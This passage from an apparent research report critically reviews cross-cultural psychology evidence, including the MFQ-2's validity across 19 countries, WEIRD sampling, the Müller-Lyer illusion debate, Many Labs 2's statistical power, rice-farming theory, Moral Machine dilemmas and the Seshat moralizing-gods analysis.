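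The division into individualizing and binding foundations looks largely American. In American data, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity another, with almost no links between them. Atari and colleagues looked for similar clusters in the 19 countries and found only one cluster in 16 of them. Ireland and New Zealand had two, one containing care and equality and the other containing the remaining foundations. Peru also had two, but equality was grouped with purity.

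The foundation with the strongest links to the others was authority in 14 countries, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Care tended to have stronger links to the others in countries more culturally distant from the United States (a correlation of 0.76 across 14 countries). These results fit a theory in which cultures share the same foundations but combine them differently. But each country's sample had only about 205 people, so the exact order of the foundations in any one country is uncertain.

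A single cluster could also come from a habit of agreeing. All 36 statements run in the same direction, so this habit would raise every score. The country averages look suspiciously like this. Egypt has the highest score on five of the six foundations and Japan has the lowest on five. Subtracting each country's overall average from its scores changes the comparison:

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
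|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, score | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Japan, score | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Egypt, relative to its own average | +0.20 | −0.62 | +0.19 | +0.24 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Japan, relative to its own average | +0.30 | −0.46 | +0.41 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Egyptians have far higher raw scores than the Japanese on every moral foundation, including care, which covers relieving suffering. Relative scores subtract a person's average across foundations, and by that measure the Japanese put more weight on care, equality and proportionality, while Egyptians put more on loyalty. But Egyptians may hold stronger moral views in general, and subtracting the average would erase that difference. The statistical alignment method can't determine whether they do, because it misses a shift that affects all of a scale's items equally.

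A validation study with mostly American participants gives another reason for suspicion. People who scored higher on purity also scored higher on a psychopathy scale (a correlation of 0.43), which includes items about enjoying manipulating other people's feelings. Support for rewarding merit correlated almost as strongly with equality (0.42) as with proportionality (0.50). A general tendency to agree with questionnaire items would help explain both results. The MFQ-2 still explained more of the variation in 30 related measures than the MFQ-1 did, with an average of 37 percent compared with 30 percent.

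### Independent tests of the MFQ-2

The clearest independent test outside the West is *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025), which analyzed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. According to a summary by TU Dortmund, the data supported the six foundations but only weakly supported grouping them into individualizing and binding ones. This matches the result in most of the 19 countries, although trainee teachers may not be typical of their country either.

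Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* as a plan, before collecting data from about 1,200 Germans. They cite recent validations in Poland and Italy, and evidence that loyalty may divide into loyalty to groups and loyalty to country. Zakharin and Bates had found a similar split in the MFQ-1. Musa and colleagues set strict standards for good fit, including a CFI above 0.95, but expect that they may have to adjust the model. None of the 19 countries met that standard under the strict model.

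*The immorality of too much money* used the MFQ-2 in 20 nations, but its reliability figures for Argentina and Belgium are identical to those from the 19-country study. The two studies almost certainly share data, so the 20-nation study is not a new test of the MFQ-2. A 2026 review of personality measures, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, found limited evidence that the MFQ-1's structure holds outside the West. It reports that the MFQ-2 has better measurement properties, but its evidence for this is the developers' own study.

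### Morality as cooperation

The main rival theory, by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, derives morality from the problems people face in working together. It predicts that people will consider seven kinds of cooperation good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Several overlap with the moral foundations. But the theory separates family from group, which the MFQ-2 combines under loyalty, and it doesn't treat purity as a separate concern. Atari and colleagues consider leaving out purity a serious omission, because it is the foundation on which non-Western populations differ most from Western ones.

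Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory in 2019 by searching ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of the seven behaviors. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered the behavior good. This is better evidence of universality than any MFQ study offers, because the societies were much more varied and nobody had to interpret a rating scale. But the study measured only whether people approve of these behaviors, not how much weight they give to each. It also doesn't show that morality consists only of cooperation, since the researchers didn't count rules about food, sex or the dead.

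Researchers have only begun to compare the two theories directly. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) compared the revised foundations with morality as cooperation as explanations of moral behavior, but a study in one country can't show which theory generalizes better across countries.

### Which comparisons between countries are safe

MFQ-1 averages are not a sound basis for ranking countries, and a benchmark that compares a language model's MFQ-1 scores with national averages has the same weakness. The questionnaire is still useful within a population where its factor structure has replicated, for example to compare American liberals with conservatives. Comparing how strongly religion predicts purity scores in different countries is riskier, because it requires equal factor loadings across those countries.

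The MFQ-2 permits more comparisons between countries. The evidence for comparing averages is strongest for care, followed by proportionality and authority. It is borderline for equality and loyalty and inadequate for purity. Even for care, two countries with samples of about 205 people each need to differ by roughly 0.15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and differences in response style could produce much larger gaps. A difference that remains after subtracting each country's overall average, such as Egypt's greater relative emphasis on loyalty compared with Japan's, deserves more confidence than a difference in raw scores.

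Neither version shows which foundation a country values most. All 19 countries scored higher on care than on equality, but agreeing with the care items takes little more than sympathy, while agreeing with several of the equality items means wanting nearly equal incomes.

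## Whether findings from Western samples hold elsewhere

The WEIRD critique rests mainly on experiments rather than value surveys. Henrich and colleagues made two claims that are easy to confuse: that psychologists study a narrow part of humanity, and that the people in this part are psychologically unusual. Anyone can check the first by counting participants, but checking the second requires comparable experiments in many societies, which are much rarer.

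### How narrow the samples are

The figure of 68 percent American samples comes from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who examined six leading journals of the American Psychological Association for 2003–2007. In one of them, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 67 percent of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates in psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

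Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, examined the same journals for 2014–2018. They counted in two ways:

| Where samples came from | 2003–2007, each country once per article | 2014–2018, each country once per article | 2014–2018, every sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| Other English-speaking countries | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| Rest of Europe | 13% | 17% | 15% |
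| Asia | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Latin America, Africa, Middle East, Israel | 1% or less each | 1% or less each | 2% or less each |

Arnett's original method counts a country once per article, so an article with six American studies and one German study counts as half American. Counting every sample makes it six-sevenths American. When the same method is used both times, the American share falls by six percentage points, with most of the difference going to Europe. Jia (2026) concludes in *Global minds and local contexts* that American dominance hardly changed, but this conclusion rests on comparing the 67 percent with Arnett's 68, which were calculated using different methods.

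These are American journals, so they exaggerate American dominance of the whole field. Thalmayer and colleagues also looked at two journals from other publishers for 2018. 49 percent of first authors in *Psychological Science* and 39 percent in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* worked at American institutions, but almost no authors in either journal worked in Africa or the Middle East. Webster and colleagues studied more journals over a longer period and found a slightly faster shift away from the United States. Thalmayer and colleagues replied in 2021 that Webster's team had distinguished only between American and non-American, which doesn't show whether Asia, Africa and Latin America had become better represented.

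In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the share of American samples made up of students fell from 67 to 39 percent. Another 43 percent came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers tend to be younger, better educated and less religious than Americans in general.

### Whether the participants are unusual

Henrich and colleagues compared industrialized societies with small-scale ones, Western societies with other industrialized ones, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. Some of their best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Students in the United States, Europe and Asia typically offer 40 to 50 percent and often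 reject offers below 30 percent. By the late 1990s, some researchers attributed this pattern to an evolved human sense of fairness.

Anthropologists and economists then took the game to 23 small-scale societies. People in some of the smallest made low offers and accepted them. In the second phase of the project, which covered 15 societies, American adults made the second-highest average offers, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In a version where the second player can't refuse, Americans gave the most, nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where more of them belonged to a world religion. Americans are therefore at one end of the human range, though not outside it, and Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the Tsimane are about as unrepresentative at the other end.

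Reasoning about space also varied. Researchers showed people an arrow pointing to their right, which was north, then turned them around and asked which of two new arrows was like it. Dutch speakers chose the one pointing to their right, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, chose the one pointing north. The review also covers differences between Western and East Asian people in attention and self-concept.

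Results sometimes differ between samples in ways that don't match the split between the West and everyone else. In another game, students could contribute to a common pool and pay to punish each other. In about half of the international samples, many students punished people who had contributed *more* than they had, which wiped out the benefit that punishment had brought in Zurich. The Chinese sample behaved like the one in Zurich, as did students in the United States, Britain and Australia.

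Henrich and colleagues also list findings that hold up widely, including the recognition of basic facial expressions, a rough sense of quantity, and the eventual understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. They could not draw a random sample of psychological effects and report how many vary across populations. They had to use the comparisons that researchers had chosen to make, and researchers have more reason to study a distant population when they expect a difference. Many comparisons also involved only two populations, which makes it impossible to tell which one is unusual.

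Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, offered another explanation for why offers in economic games differ between societies. People may interpret the games differently without differing deeply in psychology. If so, their offers would be a poor guide to how fair they are in familiar situations. The review that Baumard and Sperber were commenting on is strong evidence that some supposedly universal effects vary, but weaker evidence that Western participants are outliers in general.

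### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The critique's best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which uses two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has them reversed so that the fins open outward. Most readers of this report will see the second line as longer. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits measured the illusion in 16 societies by changing the lengths until people judged the lines equal. American undergraduates judged them equal when the line with ordinary arrowheads was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

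Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion as the corners of walls and rooms. Henrich and colleagues adopted this explanation and called the illusion "a kind of culturally-evolved byproduct". They asked what psychologists can safely assume to be universal if even the apparent length of a line depends on upbringing.

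Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. Their case combines five kinds of evidence:

- Animals of several species are susceptible to the illusion.
- The statistics of natural scenes, without any buildings, are enough to account for it.
- It works with curved fins, and even with no lines at all.
- It also occurs in senses other than sight.
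- People born blind experience it once doctors have restored their sight.

The last finding is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that people acquire the illusion by looking at corners as they grow up.

This evidence concerns where the illusion comes from. The illusion could still be stronger in some populations than in others, since everyone could be born with it and experience could adjust its strength. Amir and Firestone reexamined the old cross-cultural data on that question and found it inconsistent and affected by questionable research practices. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had tested Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait by 1901. All of them saw the illusion, though less strongly than English adults did. A few years later he reported that the Urális and Sholagas of the jungles of southern India saw it more strongly than the English, contrary to the theory about buildings.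 Rivers suspected that some of his differences came from translation problems or from how people approached the task.

More recent experiments compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States, residents of a Namibian town, and Namibian villagers. They found large differences on other visual tasks, including the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines look slanted. Jia's answer to the dispute is that culture may affect some kinds of perception and not others. That seems right, but it means the Müller-Lyer illusion can't be used as proof that culture shapes even basic perception. The findings from the fairness games and the spatial tasks are unaffected.

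### Cultural distance instead of a label

"WEIRD" sorts populations into two boxes. Henrich and colleagues never meant it as a scale, and said that their comparisons shouldn't be taken to form a single continuum. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, proposed a graded measure called cultural distance. Henrich was one of them. They borrowed the mathematics from population genetics and applied it to World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. For one question,

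distance = (*D*ₜ − *D*ₛ) / *D*ₜ

where *D*ₜ is the chance that two people drawn at random from both countries combined give different answers, and *D*ₛ is the average chance for two people from the same country. Suppose that a third of people in one country and two-thirds in another answer yes, and that the countries count equally. Two people from the combined population will disagree 50 percent of the time, and two from the same country 44.4 percent of the time. The distance is (50 − 44.4) / 50, or about 0.11. It is 0 if both countries answer alike and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The overall distance combines all the questions.

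The distances from the United States look small, so the table below also shows the gap each would represent on a single yes-or-no question if the two countries were equally far from 50 percent, on opposite sides.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Equivalent shares answering yes | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 42% and 58% | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 40% and 60% | 0.124 |
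| Great Britain | 0.046 | 39% and 61% | 0.172 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 36% and 64% | 0.114 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 33% and 67% | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 32% and 68% | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | 31% and 69% | – |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 26% and 74% | 0.186 |

Norway is Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, yet it is culturally slightly farther from the United States than Japan is. Two countries can also be about equally far from a third without being similar to each other. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance between the United States and Egypt.

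The measure compares whole distributions of answers, not just averages. Brazil and Turkey have almost the same individualism score in Hofstede's data (38 and 37), but Brazilians' beliefs and values vary more. Muthukrishna and colleagues also merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important", so that a national habit of choosing extreme options wouldn't count as a cultural difference. Merging answers doesn't correct for a habit of agreeing, and it discards real differences in how strongly people hold a view. Their accepted manuscript also probably contains a slip, because in it Uzbekistan is exactly as far from the United States and from China as those two are from each other, with identical confidence intervals.

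A bigger limitation is that an overall cultural distance counts questions about God, politics and family even when they are irrelevant to the experiment. Researchers can calculate the distance for a subset of questions, but they need a theory to choose the subset. The measure is more useful for deciding which cultures to study. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* argues that attempts to diversify psychology's samples have created a new bias, because researchers study Confucian East Asia and then generalize to all non-WEIRD cultures. Japan, Hong Kong and China are far from the extreme on the scale of cultural distance from the United States.

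### Many Labs 2

Testing a set of published effects with the same procedures everywhere is fairer than relying on a literature review. Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) did this with 28 classic and recent findings in *Many Labs 2*. They had each procedure peer reviewed in advance and gave it to about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated at the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* < 0.05), and 14 did at a much stricter threshold (*p* < 0.0001).

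Klein and colleagues then rated the countries on each letter of WEIRD, averaged the ratings and split the countries into a more WEIRD group and a less WEIRD one. Only three of the 28 effects differed reliably between the groups. Two of the three came from original studies that had looked for cultural differences. Effect size depended more on which effect was tested than on the sample or setting.

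Some writers have since cited this as evidence that culture matters little for whether findings replicate. Klein and colleagues had labeled the WEIRD comparison exploratory, and Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, doubted that it could have detected much cultural variation. They weren't neutral, since their team included Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, and one of the 28 effects was Norenzayan's own. But their main objection, that the samples were too culturally similar, is easy to check. Americans made up 39 percent of the participants, and nearly everyone else was a university student or an online worker. The average participant came from a country only 0.062 from the United States in cultural distance, slightly closer than Germany, at 0.069.

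The split into two groups also oddly placed Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay. Klein and colleagues assigned participants to a culture by the laboratory's location, although about 16 percent of them were migrants. In the United Arab Emirates, the share was 61 percent.

### Why finding no difference is not the same as showing there is none

To find out what a study like this could detect, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated it with known amounts of cultural influence. They assumed that an effect shrinks with distance from the United States:

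effect in a country = American effect × (1 − influence × distance / greatest distance)

The simulations varied how strongly a country's cultural distance from the United States influences the size of an effect. With an influence of 1, the effect disappears in the most distant country and is half the American size in a country half as far away. The simulations included 1,000 studies at each of three levels of influence, with 60 samples per study and an American effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which is typical of social psychology.

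| Influence of culture | Effect in the most distant country | Chance that the WEIRD comparison detects it |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.35 | 1% (false alarms) |
| Moderate (0.5) | 0.175 | 4% |
| Strong (1) | 0 | 28% |

Statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, is very low here. Suppose someone thinks culture is equally likely to have no influence on an effect or a strong one, and the comparison then finds no difference. That result had a 99 percent chance if culture has no influence and a 72 percent chance if it has a strong one, so the probability of no influence should rise only from 50 to 58 percent. If the alternative is a moderate influence, the probability rises only to 51 percent. In a study with 95 percent power, the same result would raise it to about 95 percent.

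If all 28 effects that Klein and colleagues tested were real, of typical size and strongly influenced by culture, about eight should have differed between the groups, but only three did. However, only about half of the effects replicated, and an effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't vary by country. If 15 were real, about four should have differed under the same assumptions, which is close to the three that did. These estimates are rough because large effects are easier to detect than small ones.

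Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also argued that the Many Labs 2 results fit strong variation between samples better than little variation. This is less convincing as an argument about culture. One standard test found variation between samples in 39 percent of the effects, but in the simulation of a typical effect, it found variation only 6 percent of the time, even when cultural influence was strong. Either culture matters more than it did in the simulation's strongest setting, or the samples differed in something else, such as translation or testing conditions. We can't tell which from the simulation, because culture was its only source of variation.

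They also reanalyzed the real data, following a preregistered plan. They replaced the two groups with cultural distance from the United States, then tried assigning people to their country of birth, and finally compared the distances between participants. Most effects of culture became slightly larger, but few became significant, and the conclusions of Many Labs 2 stayed much the same. The team presumably wanted a different answer, which makes this one more credible. But the reanalysis used the same participants and also lacked statistical power, so it can't settle the question either.

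To show that culture makes no difference to an effect, a study must estimate the difference between countries precisely enough to rule out any that would matter. This takes far more participants than detecting the effect itself. For example, if an effect is half as large abroad as at home, detecting that difference takes about eight times as many participants in each country as detecting the original effect at home.

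Many Labs 2 is more informative about the effects that failed to replicate. If an effect of 0.35 standard deviations existed only among the American participants, it would still have averaged about 0.14 across all participants. With roughly 7,500 people tested per effect, that would have been hard to miss. So researchers can't generally explain these failures by saying that the effects hold in the United States but not elsewhere.

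### How often findings replicate at all

Culture is only one reason a finding might fail in a new place. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often findings fail in general. It covers 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and their samples were typically large enough to detect the original effect almost every time (a median power of 99.6 percent).

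*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a significant result in the original direction for 55.1 percent of claims, or 49.3 percent when counted by paper. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications, which means the variation explained fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent. Some decline was inevitable because the replication teams retested only positive results, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and it ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent across the study's 13 measures.

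If a team repeats an American experiment in Nigeria and finds no effect, it may have discovered a cultural difference, but about half of such papers fail to replicate anyway. To tell which explanation is right, the team also has to run the experiment in the United States, with the same materials and at about the same time. If the effect appears in neither country, culture isn't the explanation. The Nigerian sample also has to be large enough to detect an effect of the probable true size, which may be smaller than the original paper reported. About 125 people are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780.

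A developer who wants to build an American psychological finding into a product for users worldwide should therefore first check whether it holds for Americans. Published differences between cultures can also fail to replicate, so they call for the same caution.

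## Well-known cultural differences that were tested again

### Independent and interdependent selves

In 1991, Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama proposed that Western cultures encourage people to see themselves as separate individuals with stable traits, while most other cultures encourage people to see themselves as connected to others and changing with the situation. Psychologists call such a view of oneself a self-construal. Their article presented a theory and contained no single experiment to repeat, but the theory predicts that North Americans are more individualist and less collectivist than East Asians.

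*Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) combined 83 questionnaire studies, 50 of which compared Americans or Canadians with people in other countries. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the North Americans scored higher.

| Compared with | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
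| South Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |

China and Taiwan fit the theory well, but Japan, the country researchers had compared most often with North America, does not. The Japanese results also depended on what the questionnaires asked. Americans scored 0.49 higher than the Japanese on individualism scales that asked about being unique, but 0.66 lower on scales that didn't. On the more reliable collectivism scales, Americans were more collectivist than the Japanese. Random error can shrink a difference but shouldn't reverse it, so the scales were probably measuring different things.

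Kitayama later suggested that questionnaires may be unable to detect these differences. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, objected that such explanations let researchers dismiss any result that contradicts the theory. They thought the problem was that the scales treated independence as one thing and didn't correct for people who agree with every statement. They gave 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries a questionnaire that made this correction and measured seven ways of being independent separately.

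If cultures really differed along a single axis from interdependence to independence, groups that scored high on one of the seven scales should have scored high on the others. But nine of the 21 correlations between the scales were negative, and they ranged from −0.89 to 0.88. The regional averages show why. Positive numbers in this table mean more independence than the average of six world regions:

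| Independent end of the scale | West | South and East Asia | Latin America | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being different from others | 0.85 | −0.64 | 1.04 | −1.21 |
| Feelings separate from those of family | 0.53 | −0.19 | 0.60 | 1.22 |
| Making one's own decisions | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Relying on oneself | −0.32 | −0.66 | 0.45 | −1.43 |
| Behaving the same everywhere | −0.22 | −0.79 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
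| Speaking one's mind | 0.82 | −0.82 | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Putting one's own success first | −1.01 | −0.42 | 0.62 | 1.64 |

These numbers are in standard deviations between cultural groups, so they look much larger than differences between individual people would. Westerners valued being different and speaking their minds, as Markus and Kitayama expected, but they were also the most committed to other people. Latin Americans scored more independent than Westerners on six of the seven scales, though some of those gaps were small. The two Japanese samples, unlike the other Asian samples, scored among the highest on making one's own decisions.

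China stands out again in *Situational self-assertion in self–other dilemmas among young adults in five cultures* (2026), which asked young adults about conflicts between their own wishes and those of parents or friends. Americans asserted themselves most on average, significantly more than the Chinese but not significantly more than Koreans, Taiwanese or Japanese.

The retests therefore support some contrasts between North America and parts of East Asia, but not the single axis. There is also little reason to assume that self-construal causes the other differences psychologists have linked to it. *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity* (2017) tested whether having people do something independent or interdependent first would produce some of those differences. It found no effect, though a brief exercise is a weak substitute for growing up in a culture.

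### Holistic and analytic thinking

A related theory, mainly associated with the American psychologist Richard Nisbett, holds that East Asians tend to think holistically, attending to context and relationships, while Westerners tend to think analytically, focusing on individual objects and their categories. In 2001, Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American students animated underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. The Japanese students mentioned the background over 60 percent more often. They were also worse at recognizing a fish they had seen before if it appeared against a new background, but the change hardly affected the Americans.

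In 2005, Hannah Faye Chua and colleagues tracked the eyes of American and Chinese students looking at photographs and found that the Americans looked at the main object sooner and for longer. But when Kris Evans and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2009, both groups looked mostly at the main object, and their eye movements were alike. New backgrounds made objects harder to recognize by about the same amount for both groups. The claim that Americans focus more on the main object than Chinese people do is therefore doubtful.

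Tests of reasoning have done better. Uskul, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, in *Neither Eastern nor Western*, gave a large set of tasks to 425 people in Japan and South Korea and 415 in Britain and the United States, mostly students. Their averages imply the following differences in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the East Asians differed in the direction the theory predicts:

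| Task | Difference |
|---|---|
| Explaining behavior by the situation rather than by character | 0.48 |
| Remembering events from an observer's viewpoint | 0.33 |
| Considering more facts relevant to a murder case | 0.29 |
| Grouping objects by relationship rather than by category | 0.16 |
| Rewarding an honest friend more than an honest stranger | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Punishing a dishonest stranger more than a dishonest friend | 0.09 (not significant) |
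| Drawing oneself smaller in relation to one's friends | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Feeling closer to family and friends than to strangers | −0.38 |

The first four tasks measure thinking style, and all four showed the predicted difference. The difference in explaining behavior was the largest, and *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022) found it again between people in Seoul and Los Angeles. The other three differences were small. In the grouping task, for example, participants might see a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians paired objects by relationship, such as the seagull with the sky, 63 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the British and Americans.

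The study also included 2,257 people from around the Mediterranean, who didn't fit either of the theory's two types. They paired objects by relationship more often than the East Asians did (69 percent), but explained behavior by character as much as the British and Americans did. A country that looks holistic on one task may look analytic on another, so a single "holistic thinking" score would hide these differences.

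GPT models answer more holistically in Chinese than in English, which *Global minds and local contexts* treats as another kind of evidence that the human difference is robust. That goes too far, because a model could have learned the pattern from how Chinese speakers write or from the many descriptions in its training data of how Chinese people supposedly think.

### Rice and wheat

If East Asians are more interdependent, farming may be part of the reason. Growing rice in flooded paddies takes about twice as much labor as growing wheat, and neighbors have to share irrigation water, so rice villages had to cooperate closely. In 2014, Thomas Talhelm and colleagues tested this idea on 1,162 Chinese students. Students from the rice-growing south thought more holistically and were more interdependent than students from the wheat-growing north. Comparing regions of one country avoids many of the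 other differences that complicate comparisons between countries such as China and the United States.

Hu and Yuan (2015), in *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice vs. wheat agriculture*, objected that the study had counted corn and soybeans along with wheat. Talhelm now says that "wheat" stands for dryland crops in general, which makes the theory more about rice than about wheat. In *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide* (2020), Talhelm and English surveyed more than 11,000 Chinese citizens and found the regional pattern in another outcome, with people in rice provinces reporting stricter social norms.

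But north and south China also differ in climate and history. Researchers can't assign people to grow rice for a lifetime, but the Chinese government came close to doing so in the 1950s, when it founded two state farms 56 kilometers apart in Ningxia, in northern China. One was low enough to flood for rice, while most of the other lay 50 to 100 meters above the Yellow River and grew wheat. Officials sent veterans, young people from the cities and other citizens to both farms, apparently without regard to their background. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, tested 234 farmers there. Most had grown up on the farms, and only one was born in a province that mainly grows rice.

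| Task | Correlation with living on the rice farm | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing oneself smaller in relation to family | 0.18 | 0.010 |
| Drawing oneself smaller in relation to friends | 0.07 | 0.377 |
| Treating a friend better than a stranger | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Grouping objects by relationship | 0.15 | 0.025 |

A correlation of 0.18 means the farm explains about 3 percent of the variation between people. The study was not preregistered, and the researchers added the family drawing only after the first few farmers had trouble thinking of friends. With a standard correction for testing four outcomes, the grouping result would no longer be significant. Its correlation was also only 0.04 before adjusting for differences between the two groups of farmers. The adjustment is reasonable, because older farmers grouped objects by relationship far more often and the wheat farmers were slightly older,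 but the result is less secure because it depends on that adjustment.

A bigger problem is that there was only one farm of each kind. Near-random assignment makes the people on the two farms comparable, but it can't rule out that the farms came to differ for some reason other than rice, such as a respected local leader or a feud. The significance tests treat the 196 farmers who remained after matching on age, gender, income and mother's education as independent observations, but the study has only one comparison between two communities for estimating the effect of rice. Talhelm and Dong did check some alternative explanations. For example, the farms belonged to the same state organization and introduced major reforms within months of each other.

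About a third of the rice farmers grow other crops in any given year because water is short. Growing less rice in the latest season didn't make a farmer less collectivist. Talhelm and Dong conclude that the whole community passes on the culture of rice farming. That could be true, but one would also expect this result if the farms differed for reasons unrelated to rice.

They also suggest that rice farming could help explain differences between East and West. They note that the gap between the farms was half to two-thirds as large as the East–West gaps in earlier studies using the same friendship and drawing tasks. But Uskul and colleagues, with many more participants, found no significant East–West difference on either task, though they used a computer version of the drawing task. The state farms provide the best evidence so far that rice farming makes people more collectivist, but the theory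 needs to be tested on several more pairs of farms.

### Moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine website asked visitors to choose between two outcomes when a self-driving car's brakes fail, such as killing an elderly pedestrian or a child. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. Awad's team also grouped countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, China and several Muslim countries.

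The sample is large but not representative, because visitors chose to take part and most were young, male and college-educated. People like that are probably less typical of Indonesia than of Germany, so the bias could distort comparisons between countries as well as the worldwide averages. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a more basic objection, that the website forced people to choose whether to spare, for example, a man or a woman. When they added the option of treating both equally, most people chose it. A preference on the Moral Machine may therefore show only which way people lean when they can't choose equal treatment.

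Older dilemmas about runaway trolleys avoid that problem, because participants judge whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. In the switch version, someone diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, someone pushes a large man in front of the trolley. In the loop version, someone also diverts the trolley, but the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analyzed 70,000 responses to these three versions. On average, 81 percent of people in a country accepted the sacrifice in the switch version, 72 percent in the loop version and 51 percent in the footbridge version. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

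These answers also came through the Moral Machine website, so they needed an independent test. In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues repeated experiments by the American psychologist Joshua Greene with 27,502 participants in 45 countries. Greene had found that people object more to a sacrifice that requires physical force, particularly when the death is a means of saving the others. According to *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), people in all 45 countries were more willing to accept the sacrifice in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma. The effect of physical force also appeared in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. But outside the West, it remained unclear whether this effect depended on the death being a means, because the result changed with the rules for excluding participants, such as those who already knew the dilemmas.

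Differences in how many people accept a sacrifice are less certain. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) reports that acceptance was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones in the 42-country study, and calls Bago's results broadly consistent with this. Awad's team linked low acceptance to low relational mobility, which means people can't easily replace their friends and partners. The idea is that refusing to sacrifice anyone makes a person look trustworthy, which matters more where relationships are hard to replace. Bago's team found no strong link between a country's individualism and its people's judgments, so individualism, the usual explanation for East–West differences, doesn't work well here.

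### Moralizing gods

Large societies need strangers to cooperate, and some researchers think that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing made this possible. If so, the belief should appear before societies become large. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it appeared afterwards. They used a historical database called Seshat to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years.

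Bret Beheim and colleagues found that 61 percent of the data's entries on moralizing gods were missing, because historians didn't know whether a society had believed in such gods. The analysis had counted all of these cases as societies without them.

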